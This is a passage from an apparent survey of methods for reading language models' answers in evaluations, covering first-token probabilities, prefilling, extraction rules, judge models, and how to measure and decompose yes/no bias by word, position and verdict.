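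The mismatch also affected exam scores. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, found that Gemma-7b scored 30.2% on MMLU by its first tokens and 50.8% by its written answers. Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", so the letter came third, but using the third token made the results only slightly more robust. Mistral-7b, which usually began with a letter, scored about the same either way (53.2% and 53.6%). For Gemma and the smallest Llama 2, which mismatched more than half the time, the written answers also favoured particular letters less than the first-token answers did, even after a correction for that bias. Some of the label bias that researchers had measured in early chatbots therefore came from how they read the models' answers.

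### Making sure the model is about to answer

Even when the first token is a valid option letter, it may not be the model's answer. If a reply begins "A possible answer could be C", a first-token readout records A instead of C. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) reduced both this problem and that of invalid first tokens by writing the start of the reply for the model. After the words "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", the next token is much more likely to be the letter of the chosen option.

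Prefilling raised the average accuracy of each of eight models across 14 benchmarks, by 1.8 to 25.9 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B gained the most, and its MMLU score rose from 33.9% to 72.1%. An explicit instruction in the prompt raised that score nearly as much, to 70.2%, but it lowered Mistral-Nemo's score from 65.1% to 58.1%, whereas prefilling raised Mistral-Nemo's score slightly.

Newer models can also answer a question quoted in the prompt instead of the one the prompt asks. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a prompt that quoted a reading-comprehension question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The prompt then asked how many of 100 readers who had seen only a short note about the passage would answer correctly, and allowed the replies 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Three Qwen3 models nearly always started by answering the quoted question.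 In one example, Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability of almost 1 and the five numbers a combined probability of about 5 in a trillion. Rescaling those five probabilities to sum to one still produced an ordinary-looking forecast.

The researchers compared the forecasts with whether a reader (the same model, shown only the note) answered correctly. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect reader, the correct one had the higher forecast 49% of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the figure rose to 62%. The forecasts were still poor as probabilities, with a slightly larger squared error than always forecasting 50%.

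Guo and colleagues, like Laubrock, check the options' total probability before rescaling, which they call the option mass. They treat a median below 0.5 as a warning. The scores can still be useful when the option mass is low. In a test of whether models could tell which of their own trivia answers were correct, "True" and "False" together had a median probability below one in ten million. Comparing their probabilities still ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 86% of the time.

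A high option mass can be misleading too. In one prompt for rating summaries, adding a space before each option raised Qwen3-4B's option mass from almost zero to 0.99. But all five options then began with the same token, the space, so their first-token scores were identical. A tester therefore also needs to check the scores on questions with known answers.

Probabilities that pass these checks can contain information that written answers lose. In the forecasting task, the prefilled probabilities ranked the readers better than the numbers that models wrote when they replied freely did. The written numbers hardly varied. Qwen3-14B, for example, wrote 70 for 232 of 240 passages.

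Commercial models often give testers only some of the token probabilities. OpenAI's interface returned just the 20 most probable tokens when Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) wrote *Survey Response Generation*. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* estimates the missing options' probabilities by dividing the probability outside the top 20 equally among them, but gives none of them more than the least likely option on the list. If A has 0.70, B has 0.05, C is missing and the 20 tokens add up to 0.98, C gets 0.02 before rescaling. If no option is on the list, the method records an even split, so a model that was about to write something else appears to be undecided between the options.

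For models that reason before answering, the probabilities must be read at a later position. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out that the probability of a letter at the first step is not the probability of the final answer line, which comes after the reasoning. Ahnert and colleagues therefore took the probabilities at the first token after the reasoning.

### Extracting a written answer with a fixed rule

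A fixed rule needs no access to probabilities and always gives the same result for the same reply, but it depends on the reply having the expected format. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, had four people identify the intended answer in 1,000 multiple-choice replies from eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They compared these readings with letter probabilities, with fixed text patterns such as "The answer is", and with an extractor, a language model trained to find the answer in a reply. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, agreement with the human readers was:

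| Readout | No format instruction | Model reasons first | Fixed format required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 74.7 | not applicable | 94.1 |
| Fixed patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 |
| Extractor (8 billion parameters) | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| Another human reader | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 |

A strict format makes answers easier to extract but can also make them worse. On questions about science, technology and mathematics, the models averaged 47.2% when they reasoned first and 43.6% in the strict format, using the extractor to read their answers. With fixed patterns, the averages were 44.5% and 43.2%. This gap was smaller because the patterns found no answer in 11.3% of the reasoned replies.

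Rules can also extract the wrong answer. The rule in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* takes the first character of the reply if it is a valid option letter and otherwise searches the rest. Applied literally, it would record C for any reply that begins with "Certainly".

A small formatting detail can make an extraction rule fail on much of an experiment's data. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked models about moral dilemmas, and the rule for extracting Yes or No failed on 2,400 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. All but one contained a clear answer inside emphasis marks, with a full stop before the closing mark.

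The share of replies lost depended on how the question was asked. The rule found an answer in 78% of replies when the question asked whether the model approved and listed Yes first, but in only 44% when it asked whether the model opposed and listed No first. With a more lenient rule, the estimated bias towards No fell from 0.18 to 0.13, on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

Testers can avoid format errors by restricting which tokens the model may generate. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight readouts on 32 million simulated answers to political surveys, in which open models replied as a described person. They presented the options in four versions, with and without letters and in original and reversed order, and measured agreement among the versions on a scale where 1 is perfect. In models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities. It was 0.74 when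 the model could write only a valid option in a fixed format, and 0.76 when it wrote freely and then classified its own text, which took far more computing. Prefilling the reply with "My answer is" gave only 0.32, so it improved consistency much less than it had improved exam scores.

Forcing the model to pick a valid option has the same drawback as rescaling, because a model that would have refused or hedged still gives an answer. Ahnert and colleagues caution that their survey results may not apply to benchmarks.

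### Judging the whole sentence

A reply in the right format can still mislead if the question is negative. Someone who answers "Yes" to "Don't you agree?" may mean "Yes, I agree" or "Yes, that's right, I don't". Linguists call the first convention polarity answering, where "yes" goes with the positive statement, and the second truth answering, where "yes" confirms the negative one. They usually assign English to polarity answering and Japanese to truth answering, but usage varies within each language. German and French have words for contradicting a negative, *doch* and *si*.

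Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, studied how this affects models. They collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. The models answered plain questions ("Was what Finn did wrong?") and negative ones ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?") about up to 105 short moral stories. When a reply had to start with yes or no, the researchers recorded its answer in two ways. A fixed rule used only the opening word and assumed polarity answering, while a judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, classified what the whole sentence asserted.

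Suppose Elsa has broken a promise and the model is asked, "Do you not agree with what Elsa did?" It replies, "Yes, I do not agree with what Elsa did." The token rule treats "Yes" as agreement and records approval, while the judge records disapproval. When asked the plain question, "Do you agree with what Elsa did?", the same model replies, "No, I do not agree with what Elsa did", and both readouts record disapproval. The token rule therefore records different views for the two questions, even though both replies express disapproval.

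Asking the opposite question as well does not correct this error, because both versions err in the same direction. If the question is "Do you not disagree with what Elsa did?", a model with the same convention replies, "No, I disagree with what she did." The token rule counts "No" as rejecting "disagree" and records approval again. A simple preference for the word "No", by contrast, would bias the two versions in opposite directions and cancel out in the average.

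The two readouts disagreed on 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones, counting only replies that both could classify. Three other judge set-ups re-examined a sample of the conflicts. They supported the sentence reading in 93% to 96% of conflicts over negative questions, but in only about half of those over plain questions. The 3.3% disagreement rate therefore understates how reliable the opening word is on plain questions.

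Huang and colleagues also scored each story and checked whether the readouts ranked the stories similarly. They compared scores from the opening word of each reply with scores from its full sentence, across 48 combinations of model and language. The median correlation was 0.99 for plain questions and 0.67 for negative questions, where some combinations had a negative correlation. The full-sentence scores for negative questions still correlated at 0.94 with scores from free sentences, where the model did not have to start with yes or no, so the negative wording had changed what "yes" meant but left the judgements almost unchanged.

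A separate token rule for each language would not solve the problem. In English, the models used polarity answering in 99% of replies to questions that began "Don't you think", but in only 22% of replies to questions such as "Do you not agree?", where the rates for individual models ranged from 1% to 50%.

The tester can avoid using a judge by letting letters stand for complete statements, such as "Z: I oppose what Elsa did" and "W: I support what Elsa did". Even for negative questions, scores from these letters had a median correlation of 0.91 with scores from free sentences. The tester does have to vary the order of the statements to balance out position bias.

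The judge seems fairly reliable. Native readers labelled 400 replies in four of the languages. They agreed with the judge on 95.5% of them and never assigned a reply the opposite position. Most disagreements were over replies that took a side with a reservation, which the judge counted as undecided. Nobody checked the Korean and French replies this way. The judge found a clear position in only 85% of the free sentences, while the token rule classified 99% of the yes/no replies.

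### Free text and transcription

In the study of moral dilemmas, Huang removed the answer words. Each model read a scenario with two possible courses of action and said in its own words what it would do. A judge model then recorded the reply as one course, the other, or no clear commitment.

Of the 23,035 replies, 97.5% committed to a course rather than hedging. Judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. All 159 disagreements were about whether a reply committed at all, not about which course it chose. Reordering or relabelling the judge's own options never reversed a committed decision.

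Agreement between judges shows only that they interpret the replies in the same way. In a separate test, the models rated each course of action on numerical scales. Across dilemmas, these ratings had a median correlation of 0.87 with the transcribed decisions, which is better evidence that the transcriptions capture the models' judgements. The decisions correlated equally well with forced-choice answers after Huang had balanced wording, order and labels in a crossed design. Free text and careful balancing are therefore both ways to avoid the biases of answer words. Huang used 20 well-known dilemmas with clearly described alternatives, so transcription may be harder for vaguer questions.

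The main drawback of this readout is that it needs a second model, which can make its own errors. The extractors that Molfese and colleagues tested mostly missed contradictions. The better one flagged only 1.9% of 1,000 replies in which the reasoning supported one option and the final line named another. It also sometimes solved the question itself. For one set of deliberately ambiguous replies to school science questions, it chose an option 67.6% of the time, and 82.3% of those choices were correct. When an extractor does this, the tested model's score partly reflects the extractor's knowledge.

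Some replies never commit to an answer. If models hedge more on one kind of question than on another, leaving those replies out changes the comparison, so the tester has to report them as a separate outcome.

A transcription also contains no probabilities. "I would tell her the truth" reads the same whether the model was 51% or 99% likely to write it, and the sampled answer may not show other signals inside the model. Repeating the question recovers some of this information, but even 100 samples leave a standard error of 5 percentage points when the model is evenly split. In the six-language study, 81% of the story scores from free sentences were at one end of the scale, compared with 49% of the scores from lettered statements.

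### When each readout will do

If software will act on the token, the token is the answer, whatever sentence might have followed. For any other purpose, the tester should begin by comparing about 100 full replies with the recorded answers. If none of the recorded answers is wrong, the true error rate is probably below 3%.

First-token probabilities are adequate for a plain question if the tester has access to them, the options begin with different tokens, and those tokens together hold most of the probability. Testers usually use them for base models and for measuring how strongly a model favors an option. If the options hold too little of the probability, the tester can prefill the start of the reply and repeat the checks.

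A fixed rule for extracting the answer is enough when only the chosen answer matters and the model keeps to the format. Unreadable replies must also be rare and about equally common in every experimental condition. If the question is negatively worded or replies are often conditional, a judge should classify the whole sentence, or the options should be letters that stand for complete statements.

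Having the model reply in free text and a judge transcribe its answer suits questions about decisions and opinions when the tester suspects that the answer words are biasing the result. Before relying on this method, the tester should compare the judge's transcriptions with those of a second judge and of human readers. The tester should also include some replies that contain no answer, to see whether the judge leaves them undecided.

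## Measuring how far a model leans to yes or no

A lean towards Yes or No is easy to measure if the tester knows how often an unbiased model would give each answer. Testers usually arrange this by using a balanced question set, in which each answer is correct equally often. The tester records the model's answers with a readout that has passed its checks, counts them, and reports the lean separately from accuracy.

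Bhatt and Ivanova, in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (2025), built two balanced sets from minimal pairs, sentences that differ in only one detail. In the first set, "Does an iguana bask in the sun?" is a yes-question (one whose correct answer is Yes), and replacing the iguana with a trolley makes it a no-question. The second set adds a line of context, as in "Chao is making Yan's job easier. Is Chao helping Yan?" Changing either "easier" to "harder" or "helping" to "hindering" reverses the correct answer. Each of these words occurs equally often with Yes and with No across the four combinations, so a model can't raise its score by reacting to one of them alone.

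### Distance and accuracy gap

Suppose a test has 100 questions whose correct answer is Yes and 100 whose correct answer is No, and a model gets 60 of the first group and 90 of the second right. Its accuracy is 75%. It answers No to 40 questions in the first group and 90 in the second, which is 65% of all questions, although No is correct for only 50%.

In RBCorr, Bhatt and Ivanova measure this difference by the total variation distance between the correct answers and the model's answers:

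distance = ½ × sum over all answers of |share of correct answers − share of model's answers|

In the example, this gives ½ × (|0.50 − 0.35| + |0.50 − 0.65|) = 0.15. The formula also works for three or more options. The result has no sign, so the tester has to report separately which answer the model favours.

*A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the accuracy gap, which is a model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is No minus its accuracy on questions whose correct answer is Yes. A model with accuracies of 0.90 and 0.60 has a gap of 0.30, and a positive gap means a lean towards No. On a balanced yes/no set, the size of the gap is always twice the distance between the model's yes-rate and 0.5. The sign convention varies between papers. Bhatt and Ivanova (2025) subtract the number of No answers from the number of Yes answers and divide by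 the number of questions, which would give −0.30 for the same model on a balanced set.

Both measures depend partly on skill. On a balanced set, the distance equals the difference between the numbers of wrong Nos and wrong Yeses (40 and 10 in the example), divided by the number of questions, so it can't exceed the error rate. Bhatt and Ivanova report results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a set of reading-comprehension questions. The base model had an accuracy of 59.0% and a distance of 0.410, and the instruction-tuned version had 86.6% and 0.131. The distance fell by about two thirds because the tuned model made fewer mistakes. In both cases it was almost equal to the error rate, which means that nearly all of the mistakes were still in the same direction.

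To compare models of different skill, a tester can also report the criterion from signal detection theory. The model in the example has a criterion of +0.51 and a sensitivity of 1.53. The criterion becomes unstable when either accuracy is close to 0% or 100%.

Small tests also produce leans by chance. With 100 questions of each kind, the gap of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.06, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.19 to 0.41. A distance can't be negative, so chance alone pushes its average above zero. A model with no lean and 75% accuracy would average a distance of about 0.02 on 200 questions.

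### Questions with no correct answer

Moral and political questions have no answer key, so the tester asks each question together with its opposite. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether you leave the meeting to help, and the other whether you stay in the meeting rather than help. Anyone with a settled view says Yes to one and No to the other, and someone who is undecided and answers at random says Yes half the time to each. In both cases, the share of Yes answers over the pair is 50%, so the lean is:

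lean = average share of Yes over the two questions − 0.5

If a model answers Yes to "leave" 20% of the time and to "stay" 40% of the time, the average is 30%. That is 20 points below 50%, so the lean is −0.20. The difference between the two shares shows the model's opinion, a mild preference for staying.

The two questions must be true opposites. "Is it acceptable to leave?" and "Is it acceptable to stay?" don't work, because a consistent person could answer Yes to both. "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" are also imperfect, because someone who is neutral could answer No to both.

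*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with people in three studies. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). In the first study, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans considered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did.

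When a question asks whether to act, answering No also means choosing not to act, so a preference for inaction looks the same as a preference for No. To separate the two, the second study, with 474 people, included reworded versions of the dilemmas. The models still preferred inaction, but most of them also leaned towards No and so reversed their advice when the wording changed. People did not lean towards No. The third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, found both biases again. For these dilemmas, 404 Media reports an average difference between Yes and No of 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

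In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of these biases by comparing the pretrained Llama 3.1 with its chat version and with Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chat version showed strong biases, so they concluded that fine-tuning for chat probably causes them. The study compared models from only one family, and it doesn't identify which part of the fine-tuning was responsible.

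It also seems to contradict Bhatt and Ivanova, who found that instruction-tuned models leaned less than their base versions on factual questions. One reason may be that tuned models make fewer mistakes on these questions, which limits how large their measured lean can be. Dilemmas have no correct answers, so a model's skill doesn't limit its measured lean on them.

Huang found that results like the lean in the dilemmas can combine the effects of the word, its position and the verdict, and that their direction differs among newer models. The lean is therefore not necessarily a bias toward the word "No".

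### Braun's comparison with human agreement

People who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which psychologists call acquiescence. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether models do the same. Five models answered about 7,600 questions on legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral version asked, for example, whether a sentence was a "Definition" or "Other". Yes-or-no versions asked whether the sentence defined a term, whether the model agreed that it did, or whether the model disagreed. If the models were acquiescent, they would have chosen Yes more often than they chose the matching option in the neutral version.

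In English, by contrast, when Braun changed the neutral version to a plain yes/no question, in which the second option was "No", the number of answers for that option rose by between 31% and 203%. Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards "No", whether it means agreement or disagreement. In German and Polish the wording also changed the answers, but in no consistent direction.

Braun's counts support a narrower conclusion. The English set was almost balanced, so they can also be compared with the correct answers:

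| Model | First option, neutral version | Yes, plain question | Yes, "Do you agree?" | Yes, "Do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct share | 49% | 49% | 49% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 57% |

In the neutral version, all five models chose the first option too often, four of them by a wide margin. Part of the increase in No may therefore come from losing this bias. Measured against the correct answers, three models leaned towards No on the plain question and two towards Yes.

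All five models answered Yes too often on the "disagree" questions. Braun compares each model's No answers with how often it chose the second option in the neutral version, and so reports more No answers for four of them. But "No, I don't disagree" corresponds to the first option. If "agree" and "disagree" are treated as paired opposites, four of the models lean towards Yes by 0.10 to 0.15, and GPT-4o has almost no lean.

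That doesn't establish a general preference for Yes either, because the models often seem to have misread "disagree". GPT-4o classified 89% of the definition sentences correctly when asked the plain question, but 28% when asked whether it disagreed. A score that far below chance suggests it often answered as if the question had said "agree".

### Yes/no answers against ratings

Another approach is to compare a model's yes/no answers with its ratings of the same items. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, had five models play survey respondents and judge 210 statements about values, such as whether abortion should be legal. When the models used a scale from 0 to 10, 74.5% of the ratings fell on the supporting side. When they had to answer Yes for support or No for opposition, support fell to 60.7%. People may shift in the opposite direction. Lu and colleagues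 cite a survey of Honduran households in which respondents were 13% more likely to say Yes in a yes/no format than on a scale.

The models opposed more statements in the two-way format whatever the labels were, so the word "No" can't be the main cause of the drop in support. Support was 65.7% when 1 meant support and 0 meant opposition, and 58.7% when the digits were reversed. The average, 62.2%, is close to the result with Yes and No.

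The comparison assumes that any rating above the midpoint counts as support. If a model rates a statement 6 out of 10 but does not answer Yes when asked whether it supports the statement, its threshold for Yes may just be higher than 5.

In a second task, the words Yes and No had a large effect. Lu and colleagues asked the same models about the tone of 213 news headlines. When the models answered with the letters K and L, each of which meant "positive" half of the time, they called 24.6% of headlines positive and 75.4% negative. When asked whether a headline was positive, they said Yes 23.2% of the time, nearly the same share. But when asked whether it was negative, they said Yes only 40.7% of the time. The average share of Yes across both questions was 32%, a lean of −0.18. Nearly all of that lean came from the second question, so a test that asked only whether headlines were positive would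 have found almost no difference from the neutral letters.

### Inferences with "probably" and "must"

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* provides the broadest evidence that the direction of the lean varies, with tests of 29 models on 14,320 prompts. In a typical prompt, the model is told that Savir must be at the party and asked whether it is true that Savir will probably be there. Ten of the inference patterns are valid and three are not, so the correct answer to these questions would be Yes far more often than No. The researchers therefore also asked whether each conclusion was false, which reverses the correct answer, and gave valid and invalid patterns equal weight when calculating the lean.

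They also report a "competence floor", the lower of a model's accuracies on yes-questions and no-questions. A model that always says Yes has a floor of 0, and one that guesses at random has a floor of about 50%. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 50%. A selection shows how little overall accuracy reveals:

| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on yes-questions | Accuracy on no-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
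| Qwen3 0.6B | 55% | 94% | 10% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 59% | 23% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 49% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 74% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 57% | 82% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 82% | 67% | 87% |

A model's lean is its accuracy on yes-questions minus its accuracy on no-questions, so a positive value means it leans towards Yes. Of the 29 models, 15 leaned towards Yes and 14 towards No. Qwen3 0.6B and Gemma 4 E2B had similar overall scores but leaned in opposite directions. Llama 3.1 8B had almost no lean, but only because it performed no better than guessing. Within the Qwen3 family, the direction changed with size, from +0.84 for the smallest model to −0.57 for the 4-billion-parameter model and +0.28 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

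For some of the best models, the lean comes from negated questions. Gemma 4 31B was right on about 98% of plain questions, whether the correct answer was Yes or No. On negated questions, it was right 76% of the time when the correct answer was No and 37% when it was Yes, and this difference produced its entire lean. Other models leaned just as much on plain questions. Qwen3 0.6B accepted 99.7% of valid conclusions but rejected only 3% of invalid ones.

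The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the results describe immediate answers. Logicians might dispute some of the inferences treated as valid, but when the researchers kept only the least controversial ones, 10 models passed instead of 9.

### Why the results disagree

The summary "models prefer No" fits these studies best for plain questions about moral judgements and is too broad as a general claim. Cheung and colleagues found a lean towards No in their dilemmas, and Huang and colleagues found one in all 48 of their combinations of model and language when they asked plain questions about moral stories, with an average of −0.11. The interaction between model and language accounted for 56% of the variance in the lean, so a model's lean in English is a poor guide to its lean in Korean.

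On factual questions, the direction of the lean depends on the task and the prompt. When Bhatt and Ivanova gave 16 models the questions without instructions or examples, all four model families leaned towards Yes on the questions about iguanas and trolleys, and three of the four leaned towards No on the questions with a line of context. One family, MPT, switched from Yes to No on the iguana and trolley questions when the prompt included an instruction and two worked examples, one with each answer. The later study with 12 models also used a prompt with an instruction and examples, and found a moderate lean towards No.

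*A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* describes converting a set of questions, each requiring several facts, into both yes/no and multiple-choice formats. The preference for the negative answer varied more with the format than with the content. A model may also say No because it doesn't know the answer, which is a different problem from preferring the word.

Small changes in wording can outweigh all of this. In the study of probability words, Claude Sonnet 4.6 said Yes to 23.5% of questions that began "Is it incorrect" or "Is it invalid", but to 84.5% of those that began "Is it not correct" or "Is it not valid", although the correct answers were the same. Part of this shift probably comes from how the researchers recorded answers, since they kept only the first word, which is unreliable for negative questions. Reports of a measured lean therefore need to state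 the model, language, task and exact wording.

### How an unbalanced test misleads

The same model can appear to lean in different directions if the mix of questions changes. Take the model from the first example, which gets 60% of yes-questions and 90% of no-questions right, and give it 200 questions in three different mixes:

| Yes-questions / no-questions | Accuracy | Correct share of No | Model's share of No | Distance |
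|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 100 | 75% | 50% | 65% | 0.15, towards No |
| 20 / 180 | 87% | 90% | 85% | 0.05, towards Yes |
| 180 / 20 | 63% | 10% | 45% | 0.35, towards No |

When the correct answer to most questions is no, the model's lean raises its accuracy, and the distance points in the wrong direction. The model looks less capable and more biased when most of the correct answers are yes. The accuracy gap is 0.30 in every row because it is calculated from separate accuracies for yes-questions and no-questions.

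In Braun's German data, the questions asked whether clauses in consumer contracts were void, and the correct answer was Yes for only 37 of 755. Llama 3.1 8B said No 95% of the time, which would be an extreme lean on a balanced set, but a perfect model would have said No just as often here. Llama's accuracy was 92%, although it found only 4 of the 37 void clauses, and a program that always said No would have scored 95%. Gemma 2 27B leaned towards Yes even though its answers were almost evenly split. It said Yes to 49% of the questions and called 346 of the 718 valid clauses void.

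Reporting the two accuracies separately exposes both problems, but the accuracy on yes-questions is still imprecise when there are few of them. With only 37, its standard error can be as high as 8 percentage points.

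## Separating the pull of the word, the position and the verdict

Asking a question and its opposite shows how far a model leans towards "No", but not why. When a prompt ends with "Answer yes or no", "No" is at once a rejection of the proposition, a particular word and the option printed last. A model that tends to reject propositions, one that favours the word "No" and one that favours the last option would therefore all give the same answers. A tester can remove the effects of word and position by changing the answer words or their order, but a tendency to reject would remain in any format, including when the model is used in an automated approval system.

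Multiple-choice tests also make it hard to separate a preference for a letter from a preference for its position. The system in *PageRecall* (2026) answered 50 questions and chose D 22 times, against 8 each for A and B. Asking each question three times with the answer texts in different positions, then taking a majority vote, raised accuracy from 84% to 92%. But D was always the last option, so the results don't show whether the system favored the letter or the position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four positions and found that some models avoided D, but it acknowledges that this method cannot separate the two effects either.

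A crossed design separates such causes by combining every version of one factor with every version of the others. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this on a small scale by shuffling letters and positions independently. *GYROval* (2026) describes a larger example by Brucks and Toubia, who tested all 32 combinations of five prompt features. GPT-4 chose one slot up to 92% of the time, and the bias disappeared only when they averaged over all 32 prompts.

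### A question and its opposite

Huang (2026) used a crossed design to find the causes of the yes-no bias that Cheung and colleagues had reported. The July version was titled *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, and the November revision was titled *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. The results below come from the revision unless otherwise noted. It covers ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, each pairing a model with a reasoning setting. It uses 1.35 million replies about 20 dilemmas, 19 of them word for word from Cheung and colleagues. Comparisons between models use 18 dilemmas because several Claude models refused to answer the other two.

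The basic unit is a flip pair, two forms of a question that differ in one factor. Here the factor is the verb, as in "Do you approve of sacrificing one person?" and "Do you oppose sacrificing one person?" Let p+ be the share of replies in favour of the action when the question says "approve" (the Yes answers), and p− the share in favour when it says "oppose" (the No answers). Then:

stance: z = p+ + p− − 1

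bias: b = p+ − p−

A model that favours the action 80% of the time under both verbs has a stance of +0.6 and no bias. A model that answers Yes 30% of the time to both questions has p+ = 0.30 and p− = 0.70, so its stance is 0 and its bias is −0.40. The bias runs from −1 for a model that always says No to +1 for one that always says Yes. It is twice the lean defined earlier for paired opposite questions. Huang and colleagues use half of p+ − p− in their study of six languages, so their average of −0.11 corresponds to −0.22 on this scale.

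A bias of −0.40 could have any of three causes. The table shows what a model with only one of them would do in three versions of the test:

| Only cause | Yes/no, Yes printed first | Yes/no, No printed first | Letters, averaged over meanings and orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the last option | −0.40 | +0.40 | 0 |
| Prefers the word "No" | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Tends to reject | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

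All three models have the same value, −0.40, in the first column, which is the usual form of the test. Repeating the test in that form would only measure this value more precisely.

### Reversing the printed order

The second column separates position from the other two causes. Let w be the pull that stays with the Yes or No answer, and o the pull towards the option printed first. When Yes comes first, both affect the answer "Yes" in the same way. When No comes first, the position pull works in the opposite direction:

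b(Yes first) = w + o

b(No first) = w − o

Adding the two equations and halving gives w, and subtracting and halving gives o:

w = ½ [b(Yes first) + b(No first)]

o = ½ [b(Yes first) − b(No first)]

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias in the study. Its b was −0.908 with Yes first and −0.484 with No first. Averaged over the two verbs, it answered No to about 95% of questions when Yes came first and 74% when No came first. The formulas give w = −0.696 and o = −0.212, so roughly three quarters of the bias in the usual format was a preference for the answer "No" in either position, and the rest was a preference for the last option.

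This split is exact arithmetic, so it holds whatever the model does. It describes average answers and doesn't show that the model contains two separate mechanisms. The estimate for Sonnet 4.5 is also limited because Huang used a set of four replies (two verbs in two orders) only if all four were readable, and just 43% of the sets for this configuration were complete.

The term w still combines the pull of the word with the pull of the verdict, because "No" always expresses the rejection in a yes/no question. Changing the order of the options can't separate the two.

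### Replacing the words with letters

To separate the pull of the word from the verdict, Huang had models answer with letters. One form asked whether the model approved of an action, with A for yes and B for no. Other forms changed the verb to "oppose", made A mean "no" and B "yes", or listed the two options in the other order. Combining the two verbs, two letter assignments and two orders gave eight forms.

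Let y be +1 if the chosen letter means yes and −1 if it means no. Each component is an average over the eight forms:

- Verdict attachment is the average of y.
- Stance is the average of v × y, where v is +1 for "approve" and −1 for "oppose".
- The letter pull is the average of g × y, where g is +1 if A means yes and −1 if B does.
- The position pull is the average of o × y, where o is now +1 if the letter for yes comes first and −1 if it comes second.

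A model that always picks B has a letter pull of −1. Its y is +1 in half of the forms and −1 in the other half, so its verdict attachment is 0. A model that always affirms, regardless of which letter means yes and which verb the question uses, has a verdict attachment of +1. These averages are on the same scale as b.

For the eight models that can answer without reasoning, the results were:

| Model | Yes/no: b, Yes first | Yes/no: w | Yes/no: position | Letters: verdict | Letters: pull to A |
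|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 | −0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 | −0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 | −0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.09 | +0.05 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.22 | −0.08 |
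| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 | −0.12 |

In the four Claude models with a clear lean towards No, the verdict attachment is close to zero, so their w seems to come almost entirely from the word. Labels that resemble "yes" and "no" allow a more direct test because the prompt can reverse their meanings. When Huang used the Chinese words for yes and no as labels, Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of −0.71 towards the word for no, even though that word meant yes in half of the forms. Its verdict attachment was only +0.11. With "I do" and "I do not", the pull was −0.60 and the verdict attachment was +0.16. These results cover only eight and nine dilemmas, respectively, because many replies were unreadable.

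Models can also be biased toward particular letters. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 5 strongly preferred B, so a test in which B always meant "No" would have made them appear to reject. Replacing "Yes" and "No" with A and B therefore only exchanges one response bias for another unless the tester also reverses the letters' meanings, which cancels the preference.

The July version reported a verdict attachment close to zero for every leading model it tested and concluded that models are not drawn towards rejecting. The larger study still supports that conclusion, as its most negative value with letters is −0.09. However, several of the added models tended to affirm, so verdict attachment is no longer close to zero for every model.

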